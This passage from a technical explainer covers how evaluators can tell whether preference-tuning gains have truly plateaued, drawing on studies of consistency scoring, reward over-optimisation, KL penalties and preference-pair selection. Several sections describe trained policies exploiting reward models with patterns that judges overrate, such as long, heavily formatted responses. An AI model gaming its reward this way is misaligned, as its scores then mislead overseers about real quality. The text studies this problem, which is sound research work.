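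Yet the forum training had taught the models something that the direct tests did not detect. The researchers fine-tuned two 72-billion-parameter models, one with forum training and one without, on about 7,000 pairs labelled by trained annotators. The model with forum training was then right on 65.5% of the public votes, compared with 62.2% for the other. When the fine-tuning set had 800,000 pairs, the advantage shrank to 0.7 points. Giving checkpoints the same short round of fine-tuning can therefore reveal differences between those that look the same when tested directly, but it measures what they can quickly learn rather than how they already behave.

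### The sudden drop in training loss

For most of the 72-billion-parameter run, the training loss fell steadily with the logarithm of the amount of data. At about 12.6 million pairs, it suddenly dropped. The gradients, which determine how training changes the model's weights, spiked at the same moment and soon settled. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a better and more general way to represent preferences.

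Repeated examples can't explain the drop in loss, because the run never used a pair twice. A scheduled change in the learning rate can't explain it either, because the rate stayed constant after an initial warm-up. But the benchmark scores offer little evidence of a breakthrough. AlpacaEval had peaked at 0.6 million pairs, and Arena-Hard stopped improving at about 10 million, before the drop. A formula fitted to the first 12 million pairs would not have predicted the change in loss, but a forecast of no further gain on these two benchmarks would have been about right.

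### Counting consistent success

Evaluators can also keep the prompts and responses and change only how they count successes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

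The usual score is the share of single tries that are correct. The strict score is the probability that four tries at each of the four questions in a family, 16 in all, are correct. If a model gets c of its six tries at a question right, the probability that four of them chosen at random are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With six correct tries this is 100%, with five it is 33% and with four it is 7%. Multiplying the values for the four questions gives the family's score.

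| Model | Single tries correct | All 16 tries correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The first five models score 96% to 98% on single tries, but on the strict score they average 86% and range over 12 points. GPT-6.2 Astra beats its predecessor GPT-6 Astra by 1 point on single tries, which is less than one standard error if the two models' errors are independent. On the strict score it leads by 9 points, or about 2.4 standard errors. If these had been two checkpoints on one learning curve, the usual single-try score would have shown a plateau while the strict score was still improving.

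Some of the widening of the gaps is arithmetic. If every try succeeded independently with the same probability, raising that probability from 97% to 99% would raise the chance of 16 successes from 61% to 85%. But the strict score also depends on where the failures are. If tries were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% would give a strict score of 70%, but its actual score is 92.4%. Its few failures are concentrated on questions it gets wrong nearly every time, so fewer families contain a failure. Two checkpoints with the same single-try accuracy could therefore differ in consistency.

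A more lenient count would have hidden the differences, because all five leading models got at least one of the 16 tries right in every family. When Kelly and colleagues gave Gemini 4 Carbon more time to reason, its lenient score stayed at 100% while its strict score rose from 63.1% to 80.5%. The strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

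The study tested finished models on elementary tasks, so it isn't direct evidence about preference tuning. The researchers also chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, which makes failures more common than in everyday use. But the method is easy to apply to alignment evaluations. Those that already sample several responses to each prompt can report how often all of them are acceptable without extra work.

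### Reading agreement and disagreement

The formula used earlier, S = h(Q) + noise, treats quality as a single number. With several measures, each has its own version:

S_j(n) = h_j(Q_j(n)) + noise

Here Q_j is the behaviour that measure j responds to, and h_j is the function that converts that behaviour into a score. If two measures respond to the same behaviour and only one score rises, the other score is flat because of a limit in its measure. If they respond to different behaviours, the rise shows only that one behaviour improved, and the flat score may still be accurate.

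*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) used DPO on varying amounts of preference-pair data to train a Llama 3.1 model to resist misleading arguments. With more data, the rate at which the model gave up correct answers in response to misleading arguments soon levelled off, but the rate at which it accepted valid corrections to its wrong answers kept falling substantially. The second rate kept falling because the model was becoming more stubborn, which is a different and undesirable behaviour, so the fall is not evidence that the first measure had missed further progress.

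A high score on a consistency test can also reflect more than one behaviour. *Humanity's First Exam* counts refusals as failures, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of tries. Counting those refusals as correct would raise its strict score from 63.0% to about 67%. A later checkpoint that refused less often would score higher even if it were no better at the questions.

Two measures can have correlated curves without responding to the same thing, because any two scores that improve during training tend to correlate. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, total mistakes had an r² (the share of variation explained) of 0.98 with reasoning errors, but also 0.93 with formatting errors. The comparison covered only four stages of training. Comparing results on individual prompts is more informative. If the responses that improved on one measure are mostly the ones people prefer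 on the other, the two measures probably overlap.

**An apparent disagreement may also be a difference in sensitivity.** Suppose two checkpoints answer the same 500 mathematics problems, and accuracy rises from 60% to 66%. The later checkpoint alone is right on 65 problems, the earlier one alone on 35, and on the other 400 they are both right or both wrong. A judge that picks the correct answer 90% of the time when only one is right, and otherwise chooses at random, should prefer the later checkpoint on

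(65 × 0.9 + 35 × 0.1 + 200) / 500 = 52.4%

of problems. With a standard error of 2.2 points, this is barely distinguishable from 50%, although the rise in accuracy is three standard errors above zero. A win rate of 50% would not contradict the accuracy result or prove that the judge is faulty. To test the judge, evaluators should look at the 100 problems where only one answer is right. If the judge picks the right answer on about half of those, it can't detect this improvement at all.

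| Result | Most likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Two measures of the same quality disagree on the same responses | One measure is biased or insensitive | The responses where they disagree, using people or an answer key |
| Measures of different behaviours disagree | The behaviours improve at different rates | Whether the flat measure can detect a known improvement |
| Every measure is flat, with room for higher scores | No detectable gain in the behaviours tested | Whether each measure is precise enough to show a useful gain |
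| Every measure rises | Real improvement, or a bias that the measures share | A measure with a different judge or with checkable answers |

Agreement between measures is stronger evidence when they have different weaknesses. Three benchmarks that use the same judge and reward long responses provide little more evidence than one. A change in style alone is less likely to improve results on an answer key, human comparisons and a count of harmful responses all at once.

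Adding measures also increases the risk of false alarms. If someone compares two equally good checkpoints on 20 independent measures at the 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference. Evaluators should therefore choose the main measures before looking at the results, or use a stricter significance level when testing many measures. A gain that appears on only one extra measure also needs a second training run to confirm it. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports using one random seed per DPO configuration, which limits what its results on any single metric or judge can show.

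## Checking whether the training process has stopped the gains

Scoring the same checkpoints on a new measure can reveal improvement that the old measure missed. A complementary test is to train a model with a different recipe and score it on the old measure. If it scores clearly higher on the same prompts, with the same judge and opponent, the measure's ceiling did not cause the first plateau.

### What a higher score proves

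Suppose a policy's win rate levels off at 62% on 500 prompts, and a policy trained differently reaches 70%, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors. The measure can register at least 70%, so 62% was not its upper limit.

A better result from a second recipe doesn't explain why the first policy stopped improving. If both recipes used the same preference pairs, the first one failed to learn everything in them, which means its training process had stalled. If the second recipe used different data, the first policy may have already learned all it could from the old data. Evaluators should therefore change one part of the recipe at a time, and change the data last.

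A higher score can also mislead. The new policy may have learned to write the long, heavily formatted responses that many judges favour, so the gain should be checked by people or against an answer key. A high score is also more likely to be luck when many recipes are tried. If 20 recipes are equally good, the best will score about 1.9 standard errors above the average, or 4 points on 500 prompts. The best recipe therefore needs a second training run and a test on new prompts.

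If no recipe scores higher, the result is hard to interpret because the recipes may all share the same flaw. The table lists common flaws and a change that would reveal each one.

| Possible cause | Change to try, with the measure fixed |
|---|---|
| Over-optimisation | Score earlier checkpoints, or collect labels on the current policy's responses |
| Poor reward model | Train it on more or better labels, or use a larger one |
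| Tight KL budget | Lower the penalty, or start from a better policy |
| Repetitive or easily exploited prompts | Replace them with new or harder ones |
| Uninformative pairs | Pair the same responses differently |
| Limited model capacity | Train a larger policy on the same data |

### Over-optimisation

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project as a "gold" standard and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels, and optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies.

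Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, where the proxy picks one of n responses, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d × (α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

The fitted constant α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and the fitted constant β, which is not the KL penalty, sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Setting the slope to zero shows that the gold reward for best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd.

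Both curves are nearly flat around the peak. The next table shows a best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, using the exact formula for the divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n.

| Responses per prompt | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 1.22 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 1.14 |

The gold reward changes by only 0.07 between 100 and 10,000 responses. An evaluator who tested only that range would see a plateau, even though quality peaks and then starts to fall within it.

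Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies reached higher peaks on the same gold scale. A ceiling can't explain the smaller proxies' lower peaks, because that scale has no maximum. Saturation can't explain them either, because the policy and the number of labels stayed the same. However, the gold model's labels contained no random errors, so the experiment captures mistakes in learning the labels but not mistakes in the labels themselves.

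The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement-learning formula fits win rates judged by GPT-4 for DPO and similar methods, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a much steeper fall. The researchers used online DPO, which repeatedly samples new pairs from the current policy and has a judge label them, to train policies to write stories. A fixed 32-billion-parameter evaluator rated the checkpoints on the Elo scale used in chess. With one 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and dropped to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the best checkpoint would win about 85% of comparisons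 with the last.

Saved checkpoints make over-optimisation easy to spot once the score has fallen. On a flat stretch, a better test is to collect fresh labels on the policy's latest responses, retrain the reward model and continue training. Gao and colleagues calculated how much this might raise the gold reward. If the constants stay the same in every round and the distances add up, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k. At the single-round peak the reward is βd, so four rounds would multiply it by 1 + log 4, or about 2.4. They did not test this prediction, and real gains are probably smaller because the formula fails at very short distances.

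### More labels and better reward models

More labels can also raise the peak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and beyond that point more data improved reward models of every size. Making four passes over the same comparisons did not change the gold score, but making one pass over four times as many raised it substantially. A plot of the score against training steps would therefore have shown a plateau even though new labels could still raise the score.

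*Llama 2* (2023) reports that the accuracy of Meta's reward models generally rose with more data and larger models, and had not plateaued on the data available. Annotators supplied more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, and public datasets brought the total to 2.9 million. But the later batches compared responses from newer versions of the chat model, so the curve mixes the effect of more labels with the effect of newer ones.

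The helpfulness reward model was right on only 63.2% of the helpfulness test pairs. Its accuracy was 80.7% when annotators considered one response significantly better, but 54.7% when they saw almost no difference. If later batches had contained more near-ties, average accuracy could have stalled while the reward model kept improving. The curves also don't directly measure whether the policy has saturated. The report assumes that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model makes a better policy.

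*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compared four public preference datasets by training reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on different amounts of each. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset rose with more data. SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, gave the largest average gain, 2.4% to 4.7% for each doubling. More data often made no difference to scores on RewardBench, which tests several skills, and sometimes lowered them.

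Shen and colleagues found that reward models trained on 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF scored higher on RewardBench than those trained on 140,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpful and harmless responses. The benchmark therefore still had room for higher scores. Because the difference was in the training data, the most likely explanation is that more HH-RLHF pairs would have added little about what the benchmark tested. Shen and colleagues did not train policies, so the results show saturation in reward models at most.

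They also found that accuracy is a poor guide to label quality. When they reversed 30% of the training labels, the reward models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy. Their confidence fell more, with predicted preferences moving towards 50%. This loss of confidence can lower a policy's plateau even if every ranking stays correct. Suppose one response truly has a reward 2 points higher than another, so that people prefer it 88% of the time. With 30% of labels reversed, the labels favour it 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.88 = 65% of the time, and the learned reward gap shrinks to 0.63. By the exact solution given earlier, a policy that starts out equally likely to give either response would then give the better one 65% of the time at a KL penalty of 1, instead of 88%. Reducing the penalty to about 0.3, or rescaling the rewards, would bring this back to 88%.

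Raychev and colleagues' study is evidence against the assumption in the Llama 2 report. They trained some judges to reason before giving a verdict and others to give only the verdict. The judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size, yet the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. At 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached 961, while the one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803. Both runs used the same policy model and evaluator, so 803 was not the highest score the evaluator could give or the policy could reach.

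This is good evidence of where the plateau lies, but weaker evidence of which kind of judge is better, because the two kinds also had different training objectives. The evaluator gave verdicts without reasoning and may have shared biases with the verdict-only judges. A limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

The precision of the reward matters too. *RRC* (2026) had a reward model vote repeatedly and compare each response with a set of reference responses. The gain was already substantial with 8 or 16 reference responses, and by 256 it had levelled off or slightly reversed. More votes kept improving the policies' scores on the same benchmarks, though by less each time, so a curve plotted only against the number of reference responses would have suggested a limit too early.

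### When training lags behind its reward model

Best-of-N selection uses the reward model without changing the policy, so it helps show whether poor results come from the reward model or from the training process. On reasoning tasks, Hou and colleagues found that it improved results more than training did, which suggests that training was not using everything the reward model had learned. Their other experiments identified changes to the training that helped.

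They trained a 9-billion-parameter policy with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. PPO trains an extra network to predict rewards, while GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. The policy averaged 50.7 on them before this training.

| Samples per prompt | Algorithm | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
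|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | PPO | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| 4 | GRPO | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| 16 | PPO | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| 16 | GRPO | 53.1 | 53.9 |

Changing the algorithm moved the average by at most 0.3 points. Sampling four times as many responses added 0.7 to 1.1 points with the smaller reward model and 0.1 to 0.3 with the larger one. At four samples, the larger reward model added 1.2 to 1.6 points. The benchmarks could therefore register gains beyond the first plateau, which was partly due to the reward model. However, these are small differences between single results, and the smaller reward model did better on AlignBench, a test of chat quality in Chinese. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger one fitted noise in the preference labels.

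The researchers collected more than 200,000 prompts, but adding more of them to policy training soon stopped helping much. Training the reward model on more prompts kept helping. Using 11,000 mathematics questions, they varied either the number of questions or the number of solutions per question, then tested the reward model with best-of-N selection on other problems. Results improved almost linearly as they added questions. For the same total number of solutions, having more questions worked better than having more solutions per question.

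Hou and colleagues tested for saturation, at least on reasoning. Giving the policy more prompts did not end the plateau, but using a larger reward model raised the scores. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ByteDance's researchers report that training also lagged behind best-of-N selection. Their trained policy was only about as good as the best of five responses from the starting policy.

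### A tight KL budget or a poor starting point

A KL penalty can stop a policy before it reaches the best quality its reward model supports. Lowering the penalty tests this. If the score on the same measure rises, the penalty was too strong, and if it falls, the policy was probably already past its peak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier, so loosening it could take a policy to the peak but not raise the peak. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. Aouad and colleagues' theory implies that the best limit on how far the policy moves grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a limit that suited 10,000 comparisons may be too tight for a million.

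The starting policy matters because the penalty is for moving away from it. Suppose the starting policy gives a good step-by-step answer to a mathematics problem once in 1,000 tries, and that answer earns 2 more reward than its usual answer. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the exact solution gives the good answer 0.7% of the time. If the policy had started at 10%, the same reward and penalty would bring it to 45%.

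Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, found a case in which the training process limited the gains. They split budgets of up to 20,000 training examples between supervised examples, which the model imitates, and preference pairs. When they applied DPO directly to a model that had only been pretrained, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved little however many pairs they used. Results on such tasks improved by 15% to 20% when they trained on supervised examples first, using less than 10% of the budget. Lowering the KL penalty without any supervised examples helped only slightly.

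GSM8K had room above the plateau, and supervised training kept raising scores on it. The researchers read 50 responses and found that the pretrained model often answered without reasoning. DPO on 10,000 pairs encouraged some reasoning but did not teach the required format. The pairs still contained useful information, but the model could not learn it from that starting point, so the training process had stalled. The tests covered models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

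### Prompts that no longer help

ByteDance's researchers added five million prompts to an initial million, but overall performance did not improve, and it peaked at about step 3,500 before declining. This could easily have been mistaken for saturation. About 90% of the new prompts had reward scores above 0.5, the score for a response as good as the reference, but many of the high-scoring responses were worse than the reference and used patterns that the reward model overrated.

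They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest reward scores, which are harder to learn from and to exploit, and added them to the original million. Up to step 2,000, a policy trained on the combined set did about as well as one trained on the original prompts alone. The original policy then levelled off, but the new one kept improving on the same test set until step 4,000, so the first plateau was not the test's ceiling.

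The full method, which also put mathematics and coding prompts first, raised the smaller model's overall score from 37.7 to 38.8. For the larger model, human ratings rose from 64.4 to 67.6, a statistically significant gain. The human ratings make it less likely that the policy improved only by finding a new way to exploit automatic grading.

**Raising the share of new prompts from 10% to 20% and 50% lowered overall performance.** The researchers conclude that good prompts are scarce. However, they had picked the lowest-scoring prompts first, so each larger set included prompts with higher reward scores. Because quality changed along with quantity, the experiment doesn't show that more prompts of the same quality would hurt performance. It also used only the smaller model.

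The reward source affected how long training helped. On tasks that a program could check, scores rose throughout training. On tasks where the reward model compared responses with a known answer, scores rose until about step 2,800. On tasks where it could compare them only with a selected model response, scores peaked at about step 2,100 and then fell. Averaging over all the tasks could hide these differences.

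Repeating prompts can also waste preference pairs, as the Tulu 3 experiments suggested. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a much smaller example, using a sonnet-writing task scored by overlap with a reference poem. DPO raised the score by 0.19 points with 97 pairs and by 0.28 with 65 pairs from unseen prompts. With 325 pairs from only 65 prompts, no checkpoint beat the starting model. The score was around 42 in every case, so it had room to rise, but overlap may be a poor measure of a sonnet, and differences this small could be noise. The paper suggests that the model and datasets were too small for DPO to help, but it did not test that explanation separately.

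### Choosing different pairs from the same responses

The cleanest fixed-measure test in this literature comes from *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which kept the prompts and optimiser the same while varying the number of responses sampled per prompt. The researchers sampled the responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and scored them with a reward model. The usual method trains the model with DPO on pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. With 5, 20, 60 and 400 responses per prompt, this method's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 45.2%, 46.9%, 43.0% and 42.0%.

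The researchers then changed the rejected response from the worst of the 400 to one about two standard deviations below the prompt's average reward. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 42.0% to 49.1%. The benchmark has 805 questions, so this difference is roughly 2.8 standard errors even if we ignore that both policies answered the same questions. The gain rules out both a ceiling near 42% and the possibility that training on the sampled responses could bring no further improvement. The Arena-Hard result also improved, from 34.5% to 37.3%.

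| Rejected response (chosen response is the best of 400) | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0% |
| 2 standard deviations below average | 49.1% |
| 1 standard deviation below average | 48.3% |
| Average | 48.2% |
| 1 standard deviation above average | 42.3% |
| 2 standard deviations above average | 28.4% |

A preference pair can be uninformative because its responses are too similar or too different. Xiao and colleagues explain the second problem with extreme value theory. The expected gap between the best and worst of n rewards grows roughly as 2σ√(2 log n), where σ is the standard deviation. DPO soon learns to separate the best response from the worst, and its loss then provides little further signal. The loss weights each pair by 1 − sigmoid(margin), where the margin is computed from the policy's own probabilities. This weight is 50% at a margin of 0 and 1.8% at 4.

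This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The DPO loss uses a different gap from the reward model's, and that gap starts at zero for every pair. Training on the extreme pairs also gave the lowest loss, so the policy learned to separate them but improved less from doing so. Perhaps the worst of 400 responses tends to fail in an obvious way that the policy would rarely repeat.

The researchers' practical version uses the worst of 5 responses as the rejected one and the best of all n as the chosen one. The worst of 5 draws from a bell curve averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, not 2, but the table suggests that this makes little difference. With this method, increasing n from 5 to 200 improved all four models they tested, apart from a slight drop at the end for one. With a different reward model, performance rose and then reached another plateau. Removing one bottleneck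 had exposed another, and there is no equivalent test for the second plateau.

Adding rejected responses can cause a similar problem. *DynamicPO* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, reports that with one variant of DPO, performance collapsed as the number of rejected items grew, although the training loss kept falling. Another variant improved steadily on the same music dataset, from 0.639 with one rejected item to 0.675 with 19. Applying the study's own method to that variant raised the result to 0.684, so performance could still be improved even where it had not collapsed. Because the task was choosing items rather than writing responses, the study is only indirect evidence about language-model alignment.

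### What rankings leave out

Some information may be missing from preference pairs no matter how many pairs are collected. Suppose a policy can't distinguish two kinds of problem and has to use one strategy for both. A direct answer scores 10 on eight of ten problems and 0 on the other two. A careful answer, which includes checks of its steps, scores 9 on the eight and 10 on the two. Direct answers average 8.0 and careful ones 9.2, but annotators prefer the direct answer 80% of the time, so training on their labels would favour the worse strategy.

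Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) proved a general version in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of m strategies, and later training as learning which strategy to use for each prompt. For any such model and any training method that uses only rankings, there is some goal on which the trained policy's average quality is below the best achievable by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m. This holds even with unlimited, error-free labels on any responses the method selects, provided that prompts far outnumber strategies.

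Noisy labels can sometimes supply the missing information about how much better one response is than another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a more lopsided vote implies a larger reward gap. Zhao and colleagues object that it is hard to verify that real disagreement follows this formula. They also prove that the problem remains under another version, in which the odds equal the ratio of the two qualities. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) similarly concludes that no method using only rankings can always find the best model. During one DPO run in that study, the loss rose steadily on some validation examples and fell on others.

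The theorem describes a worst case and doesn't establish how often real training comes close to it. In a modest accompanying experiment, the researchers took 50 reasoning questions, each with two correct responses, only one of which backtracked to check or revise its work. A language model acting as the annotator preferred the response without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. Training on such preferences could discourage a useful habit, but the researchers did not train a policy on them or show that they caused a plateau.

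A win rate can't detect this problem because, like the labels, it doesn't record how much better one response is than another. In the example, a policy that switched to careful answers would raise its average quality from 8.0 to 9.2 but lose 80% of comparisons with the old policy. To test for this cause, evaluators need a measure of how good each response is, such as a score or a count of serious failures. They can then add some scored examples to the training data. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the shortfall within a constant factor, and the number of scores it needs grows only as (log m)².

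### Limited model capacity

A policy may stop improving because it is too small to learn more from the data. The obvious test is to train a larger policy with the same recipe. If the larger policy scores higher, the measure could still register improvement, but this doesn't prove that the smaller policy had reached its limit, because larger models usually start out better.

The gains from training are more informative, and they tend to be smaller for larger policies. Using a 32-billion-parameter reward model, Hou and colleagues found that the average gain on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. Gao and colleagues similarly found that a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than one with 1.2 billion, although both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If the small policies' capacity had been the main limit, the larger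 ones should have gained more. More likely, a policy that already does well has less to gain from a fixed reward model, though higher starting scores may also have left less room for improvement on some benchmarks.

Evaluators can test capacity more directly by training the small policy on a larger policy's best responses and scoring it on the original measure. If the score rises, the small model could represent better behaviour than its earlier training produced. Meta trained its smaller Llama 2 chat models on such responses from its 70-billion-parameter model, but left the effect for later study. If the small policy still can't match the larger one after imitating many varied responses, and repeated sampling doesn't produce better answers either, limited capacity is the most plausible explanation.
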